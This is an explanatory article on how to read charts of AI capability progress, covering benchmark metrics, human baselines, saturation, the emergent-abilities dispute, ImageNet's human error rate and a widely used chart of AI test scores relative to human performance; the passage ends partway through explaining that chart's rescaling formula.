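# How to Read Charts of AI Capability Progress

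## What a capability chart plots and how the same progress can be drawn

An AI capability chart shows how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems do on some test, usually over several years. People use such charts to argue that AI is advancing fast, that progress is slowing, or that machines are about to pass human ability at some kind of work. Most of the charts are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a benchmark was a horizontal groove used as a reference point for measuring heights. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators are to use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

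The scores on a chart are facts about how particular models did on particular tasks. Much of the argument about the pace of AI is about the shape of the curve, which depends on the choices of whoever drew the chart as well as on the scores.

### The parts of a chart

The vertical axis shows the metric. A common one is accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Error rate gives the same information, since it is 100 percent minus accuracy. A gain of ten percentage points does not represent a fixed amount of ability, because the gain depends on which problems are in the test. If 40 of a test's 100 problems require the same technique, a model that learns the technique can gain 40 points at once. If only four of the 100 require it, the same advance adds four points, which a reader might take for noise. Such scores usually show which of two models did better, but they are a poor basis for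 claiming that one year brought twice the progress of another.

The horizontal axis usually shows time, but each point can be dated by when a company released the model or by when someone ran the benchmark on it. These dates can be many months apart. Suppose a laboratory tests a January model in September, using better supporting software than was available in January. A chart by release date would place the score in January, when nobody could have obtained it. A chart by test date would make the model look newer than it is. Some charts have no dates and plot scores against the size of the model or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

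No chart shows every model. For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues collected the leading scores on 60 language-model benchmarks from public leaderboards. They found that different leaderboards for the same benchmark could use different test setups and scoring criteria. Many leaderboards also lacked the newest models, so a gap in a curve can mean that nobody ran the test.

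Chart makers often add a frontier line, which runs through the best score that any system had reached by each date. If successive models score 40, 55, 50 and 62, the line goes 40, 55, 55, 62. The line cannot fall, and it favours lucky results. If ten equally able models each have a 60 per cent chance of getting any question right on a 100-question test, chance alone will typically spread their scores by about five points either way, and the best of the ten will score around 67 on average. A frontier line drawn through that score would show progress even though the models are equally able, and it would stay at that level until another model scored higher.

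The horizontal line that charts label "human" marks a human baseline, the score that a particular group of people got on the benchmark under particular conditions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much that score changes with the conditions when the questions stay the same. They had 153 people answer questions about pictures, using 960 items from ten existing benchmarks. The picture stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before the picture or only after it. Online participants got 66.9 per cent right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then the question, and 81.0 per cent when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the picture. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first figure and 6 beat the second.

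Readers usually can't tell from a published baseline which kind of line is on the chart. Kang and colleagues also went through 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of this type, and found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one of the 101 stated a time limit. For V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is nearly 99 per cent, but their own participants did not average above 61 per cent under any condition. The comparison is rough, because they used a sample of 96 items on a screen of fixed size and people could not zoom in. Where papers omit details of the original human studies, those studies may still have been careful.

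*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only to benchmarks that state it and explain how they obtained it. Its criteria also cover whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reports to give the experts' fields, the statistical uncertainty of their score and any differences between their test and the AI's.

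### When a curve goes flat

A plateau is a stretch of a curve where scores barely rise. Models may have stopped improving at the task, or the test itself may be limiting their scores. Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice, which is often below 100 per cent because some of the answer keys are wrong. If 5 per cent of the keys are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score about 95 per cent. Scoring software can also lower the ceiling by rejecting correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where OpenAI reported that the automatic checks on many frequently failed tasks rejected solutions that worked.

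A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish them. Models can all score above the human line and still differ clearly from one another, so a benchmark can remain useful after they pass that line. The leading models can also be tied at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They note that a new kind of model can separate the scores again.

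They also measure the loss of separation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap (how much chance alone would typically move it) and call the result R. Their index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when it is much larger. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

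That count depends on the number of questions used in the formula. Say a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 90. The usual standard error gives an R of about 1.6 and an index of 0.09, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues, however, replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. With about 32 questions in the formula instead of 1,000, the index becomes 0.93, which is very high. When they tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking is therefore safer to quote than "nearly half".

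### Linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales

On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 110. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 200. Exponential growth appears as an ever steeper curve on a linear scale and as a straight line on a logarithmic one. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so it cannot plot the scores of early models that solved nothing on a test.

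Percentages need different treatment because they cannot exceed 100. A common remedy is to plot log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This scale does not flatten as scores approach 0 or 100. A success rate of 50 per cent gives log-odds of 0, 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) gives about 2.2, and 99 per cent (odds of 99 to 1) gives about 4.6.

Suppose a model's log-odds on some test rise by 1 each year, starting from −4. Its accuracy will go from 2 per cent to 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. A chart of accuracy would show progress speeding up in the first half and slowing down in the second, although the yearly gain in log-odds never changed.

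Log-odds have problems near the top of the scale. If 5 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores only about 2.9 in log-odds, so the curve still flattens. High scores also depend on very few failures. On a test of 200 questions, the difference between 98 and 99 per cent is two questions, or 0.7 on the log-odds scale.

### One model family, ten steps

An invented example shows the effect of the metric. A task has ten steps, and a system must get all ten right to finish it. In four successive years, the best model gets each step right with probability 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. If the steps are independent and the model can't go back and fix mistakes, its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰, where p is the probability of getting each step right.

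| Year | Accuracy per step | Error per step | Log-odds per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 2.94 | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 4.60 | 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by ten points, then five, then four. On an axis from 0 to 100, the line starts high and flattens, which makes progress look as if it is running out. The error rate on a linear scale shows the same curve upside down. On a logarithmic scale, the error line falls steadily for two years and more steeply in the last, because errors halve, halve again and then drop to a fifth. Log-odds rise by about 0.8, 0.7 and 1.7, so that line also climbs steadily and then steepens. Success on the whole task rises by 24, 25 and 31 points. That curve is nearly straight, and the model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time.

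The same progress looks like a sudden jump if the task is longer. With a hundred steps, the model's chance of finishing is practically zero in the first two years, 0.6 per cent in the third and 37 per cent in the fourth. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would more likely than not fail every one in year three. The chart would then show zero for three years and a jump in the fourth, even though the model's accuracy per step had only risen from 95 to 99 per cent.

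Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model with accuracy p on each step can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. At a 50% success rate, the four models in the table can complete about 3, 7, 14 and 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short questions can give an impression of slowing progress while the length of task that a model can finish is growing exponentially.

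The rule assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but their own experiments show that it often does not. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without writing out any reasoning, fell below 50 per cent success within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy would have lasted about 69. Part of the cause was the models' own mistakes, since later accuracy dropped further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. On real tasks a system may also notice and repair an error, which raises its chance of success. The formula p¹⁰ explains why curves can differ so much in shape, but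 it is at best a rough guide to what a given model will score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, this arithmetic became central to a public argument about whether anyone can foresee what larger AI models will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered results from many earlier papers. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. Their charts showed training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis.

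A typical case was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA family did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. On another test, Word in Context, the largest GPT-3 model stayed at chance. OpenAI suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, but a later Google model, PaLM, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes OpenAI had proposed.

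Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection, warning that accepting only exact answers can make many small improvements look like one jump. For six tasks they also plotted cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, and found that it improved even among the small models whose scores were at chance. But they did not think the scoring rule fully explained the jumps, which also appeared in classification tasks, where there are no intermediate steps to get wrong, and under metrics that give partial credit.

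*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the objection into a theory and tested it. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. The paper starts from the well-documented finding that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of parameters, the loss is (N/c)^α, with c a positive constant and α a negative one. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer of k tokens has to match exactly, the chance of success is roughly the chance for one token raised to the power k. This is the ten-step calculation again, with digits of an answer in place of steps. For long answers, the success rate rises suddenly as the model grows. If researchers instead count the wrong tokens, a metric the paper calls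 token edit distance, the expected count is about k times the chance of an error on one token, and the curve is smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues then had GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance. The researchers also generated many more test problems and found that the small models had low but above-chance accuracy, which a short test had measured as zero.

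Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed jumps came. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had listed by hand: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the option the model rates most probable is correct and 0 otherwise. That percentage would mean less if the same two metrics also scored most of the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics. They could check this directly for LaMDA. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

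The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. A family of small image-recognition networks got gradually better at reading handwritten digits as the networks grew. When the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, the same family appeared to acquire the skill abruptly. Their appendix also weakens one of the earlier defences. Wei and colleagues had used two partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, that compare a model's text with a reference text, but both change sharply when the error rate changes a little.

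Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in it shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that anyone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 does not help them. He agreed that a smooth metric would be valuable if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing score from small models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also showed that even the cross-entropy loss had a large kink on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the dispute to an athlete learning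 to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like a row of hurdles, and often nobody knows beforehand how to split them into simpler parts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only in hindsight, once a sudden improvement has made it clear where to look.

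These replies challenge only the inference from "smooth under some metric" to "nothing sudden happened", not the rescoring experiments themselves. The challenge is correct for a person deciding whether to rely on a system, since the model in the hundred-step example did become useful in a single year.

Researchers have since tested whether smooth metrics help with forecasting, with mixed results. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the scores on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks through each stage of their calculation. On one set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the options lowered the share to about 40 per cent, and converting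 the result to right-or-wrong accuracy lowered it further. Using the Brier score did not restore this relationship. A forecaster also has to know how much probability will go to each wrong option. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a more hopeful test with 25 bodies of training text, in which continuous metrics made results on five benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable from runs with 0.01 per cent of the full compute.

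Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, against the loss a model had reached in training. Performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ in their random starting values. On an addition task, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error.

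*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks sudden jumps in ability during training. The researchers used Pythia, a suite of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a different point in each run. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns from after the jump into the copy saved before it, that copy gained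 most of the ability.

That is good evidence for sudden learning inside a single training run, but the models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple. A chart of averages might not show the jumps, because ten runs that jump at different times average out to a gradual slope. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

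### Questions to put to a chart

The charts and measures in the cases that follow run from ImageNet, a test of image recognition, to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The same questions apply to each of them:

- What did the testers score: single answers or whole tasks, and with or without partial credit?
- Who were the people behind the human line, how many of them were there, and did they work under the same conditions as the models?
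- How did the makers of the test choose its tasks, and did they look at what models could already do before choosing?
- What test setup did each model have, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget, and was it the same for every point?
- If someone redrew the same results as error rates, as log-odds or as success on longer tasks, which bends in the curve would still be there?

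## ImageNet and the 5.1 per cent human error rate

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that researchers have sorted under nearly 22,000 nouns. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge to classify photographs from 1,000 of these categories. Early in 2015 the best error rate on the contest's test images fell below the human baseline of 5.1 per cent, and claims of superhuman image recognition followed. That baseline was the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest.

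### The contest and its error curve

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's rules. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then submitted guesses for 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not determine which of the two the label named. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted an answer as right if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error rate is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong. The stricter top-1 measure allows only one guess.

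| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 0.93 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 1.06 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1.63 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 2.02 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 2.63 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.30 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 3.77 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last two from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, and beat the runner-up by almost ten points. The error curve is nearly flat by 2017 because only about two points of error remain. The log-odds rose slightly more in each of 2014 and 2015 than in 2012.

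The first three points also come from slightly different tests. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog to test finer distinctions, a change that later affected the human score considerably.

In February 2015, between two contests, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 per cent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first result below the human rate of 5.1 per cent. They got it by combining the answers of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71 per cent on a similar set of images, still above the human rate. The same four researchers introduced ResNet later that year, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits it with being the first to beat the human rate.

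### One trained annotator

Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes how he set the human score. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry, had just reached an error rate of 6.7 per cent, and he wanted to know how people would do. He built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each. He and his colleagues first considered hiring crowd workers, then paid undergraduates. People in his own laboratory found the task very hard. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 categories, their error rates were as high as 13 to 15 per cent.

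Karpathy decided to do the labelling himself. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, at about one a minute. A second expert practised on 100 pictures and labelled 258. Russakovsky and colleagues published both results:

| | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
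| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet therefore lost to one expert and beat the other by a wider margin. Only the better expert's error rate, 5.1 per cent, became the human line on charts. Karpathy says on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

Karpathy's score is also an estimate from a sample. He got 76 of the 1,500 pictures wrong, and with a sample of that size chance can easily move the error rate by a percentage point in either direction. Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, which differs from Karpathy's by about two pictures in 1,500. That is too small a difference to show that their system was better than even Karpathy. ResNet beat his score by a much clearer margin later in the year, with an error rate of 3.57 per cent.

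In a February 2015 update to his post, Karpathy objected to using a single number. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote. "It lives on a tradeoff curve." People make fewer errors if they put in more effort and know more. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3 per cent, with about 2 per cent as an optimistic limit. The contest winners first beat a human error rate of 12 or 15 per cent in 2013, but the 2015 winner had not yet reached 3 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts three years between untrained and trained human level, somewhat longer than the contest winners' scores alone would give.

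There is some evidence that a group would do better. Both annotators labelled the same 204 pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but five. Russakovsky and colleagues count this as an error rate of 2.4 per cent for an "optimistic" human, against 4.9 per cent for GoogLeNet. The comparison favours the humans, because the two annotators had ten guesses per picture between them and GoogLeNet had five.

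### Dog breeds and unfamiliar labels

Russakovsky and colleagues reviewed the mistakes on the 1,500 pictures by hand. They attributed 28 of Karpathy's 76 errors to fine distinctions between similar kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird. GoogLeNet made only 7 errors of that type. The test has about 120 breeds of dog, and *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, illustrates the difficulty with the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. In another 18 cases, Karpathy had not realised that the right category was on the list, though the label usually clearly fitted once someone pointed it out. Four more errors came from having too few example photographs. For example, he might rule out a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, because the dog in the picture was brown and all 13 examples were black.

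GoogLeNet made 102 errors, many of them of types that people rarely make. It missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. Colour filters on the photographs accounted for 13 errors, and drawings, statues, plush toys and similar depictions accounted for about 6. None of Karpathy's errors fell into these three categories. Images with several objects accounted for 24 of GoogLeNet's errors and 12 of Karpathy's.

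A person can score below 100 per cent on labels that people supplied because the labellers had an easier task. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the organisers searched the web for the name and asked crowd workers to say yes or no to that label for each picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose among all 1,000 labels.

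"Better than humans" in 2015 therefore meant that a combination of six networks made very slightly fewer errors than one person who had spent about a week learning a catalogue of 1,000 labels, many of them names of animal breeds and species. Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their system failed on 49 per cent of the pictures labelled "letter opener".

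### People and models on new photographs

A test that a field uses for years may stop measuring general skill, because researchers keep whatever works on those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, checked for this by running a broad range of existing models on a new set of test photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 per cent, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If researchers had only been tuning their models to the old pictures, the later gains should have shrunk on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder and the models could not generalize to them.

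Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, asked whether people also do worse on the new pictures. They first fixed two problems with the scoring. Top-1 accuracy counts a model as wrong for naming a desk in a picture labelled "laptop", while top-5 accuracy can make hard distinctions trivial. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can guess all five. Three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures and marked each as correct or incorrect. They found that about 18 per cent of the pictures in the original set had more than one correct label. Their new measure, multi-label accuracy, allows one guess and accepts any correct label.

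Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They practised on particular animal families, took advice from a dog-show judge and wrote a labelling guide with detailed entries for 431 categories. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each labelled 2,000 pictures, half from the original set and half from the new one. The median labeller spent 36 hours. The table gives their multi-label accuracy next to that of the best model they tested, which had been trained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet.

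| | Original pictures | New pictures | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the original pictures, the best model did better than labellers A and B, practically the same as D, and worse than C and E. On the new pictures, all five labellers did better than the model. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points, while no labeller's fell by more than 0.9. The labellers were also clearly better on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, but animals, especially dogs, lowered their overall accuracy. Nine of the ten pictures that all five labellers got wrong showed dogs, while 19 of the 27 that all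 72 models got wrong showed objects.

Shankar and colleagues also looked back at the claims of 2015 and found that, on their measure, the five labellers were 3 to 9 per cent better than the models of that time.

The labellers were not typical, since they had all helped write the study. Three of them had also reviewed the test pictures beforehand, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. Labellers D and E had not seen the pictures, and both still scored above the best model, D only slightly. The same people also decided which answers were correct. To limit bias, they could not look up their own answers and judged them mixed in with the models' answers. These limitations do not easily explain why the models lost so much accuracy on the new pictures while the people lost almost none. A later analysis traced the drop in the models' scores to a statistical bias in how Recht's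 team had picked the new photographs. If that is right, the bias favoured pictures that were harder for models but no harder for trained people.

### Wrong labels and the plateau near the top

A few bad labels made little difference when programs got 28 per cent of pictures wrong, but at an error rate of 5 per cent, they may account for much of the remaining error.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 pictures of the validation set, on which researchers usually measure top-1 accuracy. They kept the old label wherever six models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, they had five people judge whether each label the models suggested was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They dropped the remaining 3,163 pictures, which had no label left.

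They then compared the models' scores on the old and new labels. One extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Roughly half of the late gains on the standard chart therefore disappeared under the improved labels.

The "desktop computer" category helps explain the loss. Most pictures with that label also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories too. A program that recognised everything in the picture and named one of the objects at random would match the official label about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71 per cent of the time. The organisers had labelled the training pictures in the same way, so the models had learned which of several correct answers was likely to be the label. This raised their scores without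 making them any better at recognising objects.

The most recent relabelling found still more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judge about 12 per cent of the original labels to be incorrect. They trained their own annotators, had them study similar categories together and rewrote category definitions that did not fit the pictures. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder. The contest organisers had found only 5 wrong labels, or 0.3 per cent, when they checked 1,500 test pictures. Some of the difference must come from the stricter definitions.

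If 12 per cent of the labels are wrong, a program that identified every image correctly should score 88 per cent on top-1 accuracy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best system reached 91 per cent in 2021, and the record rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. On Volkov's count, then, at least three of those 91 points came from reproducing wrong labels. The plateau is weak evidence of whether image recognition had stopped improving, because a better program could have scored lower. When Volkov and colleagues switched to their new labels, scores rose by at most 1.2 points for conventional image classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which are general-purpose systems that accept pictures as well as text.

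These later figures also use a different measure from the human line. Many charts, including the one in Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), plot top-1 accuracy, but Karpathy's 5.1 per cent error corresponds to 94.9 per cent accuracy with five guesses. If that line were drawn on a top-1 chart, the 2021 record would still be below "human level", six years after models passed it with five guesses.

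### The advance behind the curve

Little of this casts doubt on the steep part of the curve. Bad labels cannot explain a fall in error from 28 per cent to under 7, and the models kept their order when they were tested on new photographs and when they were scored more generously. After AlexNet won in 2012, most teams in the next contest switched to deep neural networks of the same general type. Beyer and colleagues, who criticise the labels, still note that methods which did well on ImageNet usually did well in other tasks and domains. ImageNet was a good guide to which methods worked, but a much poorer guide to how machines compared with people. By about 2020 it had also become a poor guide to small differences between the best models.

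ImageNet's classification contest ended in 2017, but Volkov and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. They also report that most researchers still compute it with the faulty labels from 2012.

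## The chart of AI test scores relative to human performance

ImageNet is also one of twelve tests on a chart that scientists and journalists have often used to show how fast AI is improving. Each test has its own line, which starts at −100, and a horizontal line at 0 marks human performance. The oldest lines take many years to reach 0, while newer ones get there in a few. The chart puts these different tests on one axis by rescaling every score, which affects how steep the lines look and when they reach the human level.

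### From six tests to twelve

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) contains the first version of the chart, which had six tests and a scale from −1 to 0. The caption describes it as a chart of benchmark saturation, and the paper uses it to argue that tests quickly become too easy for models. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machine learning models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance but now took only a few years. When researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, they judged that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", but models saturated it within a year.

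Kiela and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that language models had human-like abilities. They blamed the appearance of such abilities on tests that were accidentally easy and on the "narrow criteria used to define human performance". Their remedy was a website, also called Dynabench, where people write new questions to try to make a current model fail, and other people check that the questions are sound. Earlier work of this kind had found that models that could score above 90 per cent on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another got no more than 50 per cent on questions people had written to fool such models. Some of that drop is inevitable when questions are designed to defeat a model, so the lower figure does not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, but the drop does show that the high scores depended heavily on the kind of question in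 the old tests.

Two years later, Kiela and three colleagues called their own chart "hopelessly outdated" in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the blog of the AI company Contextual AI. They noted that scientists and publications were by then using the old chart as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) uses the data from their update, which covers six more tests. Its scale runs from −100 to 0, and it labels each test with an ability.

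| Test | What it contains | Label on the chart | Charted since |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition | 2021 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | Speech recognition | 2021 |
| ImageNet | Photographs to classify | Image recognition | 2021 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Questions about a passage of text | Reading comprehension | 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some questions that have no answer | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | 2021 |
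| GLUE | A mixture of language tasks | Language understanding | 2021 |
| SuperGLUE | A harder mixture of language tasks | Nuanced language interpretation | 2023 |
| HellaSwag | Scenes for which the model picks the likeliest continuation | Predictive reasoning | 2023 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | General knowledge tests | 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | Complex reasoning | 2023 |
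| GSM8K | School-level word problems | Math problem-solving | 2023 |
| HumanEval | Programming problems | Code generation | 2023 |

Our World in Data explains how it chose the chart's labels, but the labels are much broader than the tests. A program could get every MNIST digit right and still be unable to read a handwritten letter. In SQuAD 1.1, the answer is always a run of words the model can copy from the passage. Kiela and colleagues stress that this format does not represent even the narrower problem of answering questions about a given text.

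None of the twelve lines goes beyond 2023. The six older ones may stop by early 2021, because the blog post laid its new results over the original figure. *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), the dataset behind the chart, has no results for seven of the years between 1998 and 2009, so the lines in the early part of the chart join distant points. Our World in Data last updated the scores in April 2024 and plans the next update for January 2027. A reader who sees the chart in late 2026 would therefore be looking at models about three years old.

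The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) extends the series to 2024 and adds MMLU, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and BIG-Bench to the six original tests. According to its caption, some of the earlier results came from systems that were not general-purpose. The program that read digits could not transcribe a telephone call, so several lines above zero did not mean that a single system had all those abilities.

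### How the scale works

For a test on which higher scores are better, the formula is:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − human) ÷ (human − first score)

The first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. The formula always converts this score to −100 and the human score to 0. For error rates, where lower is better, the sign has to change.

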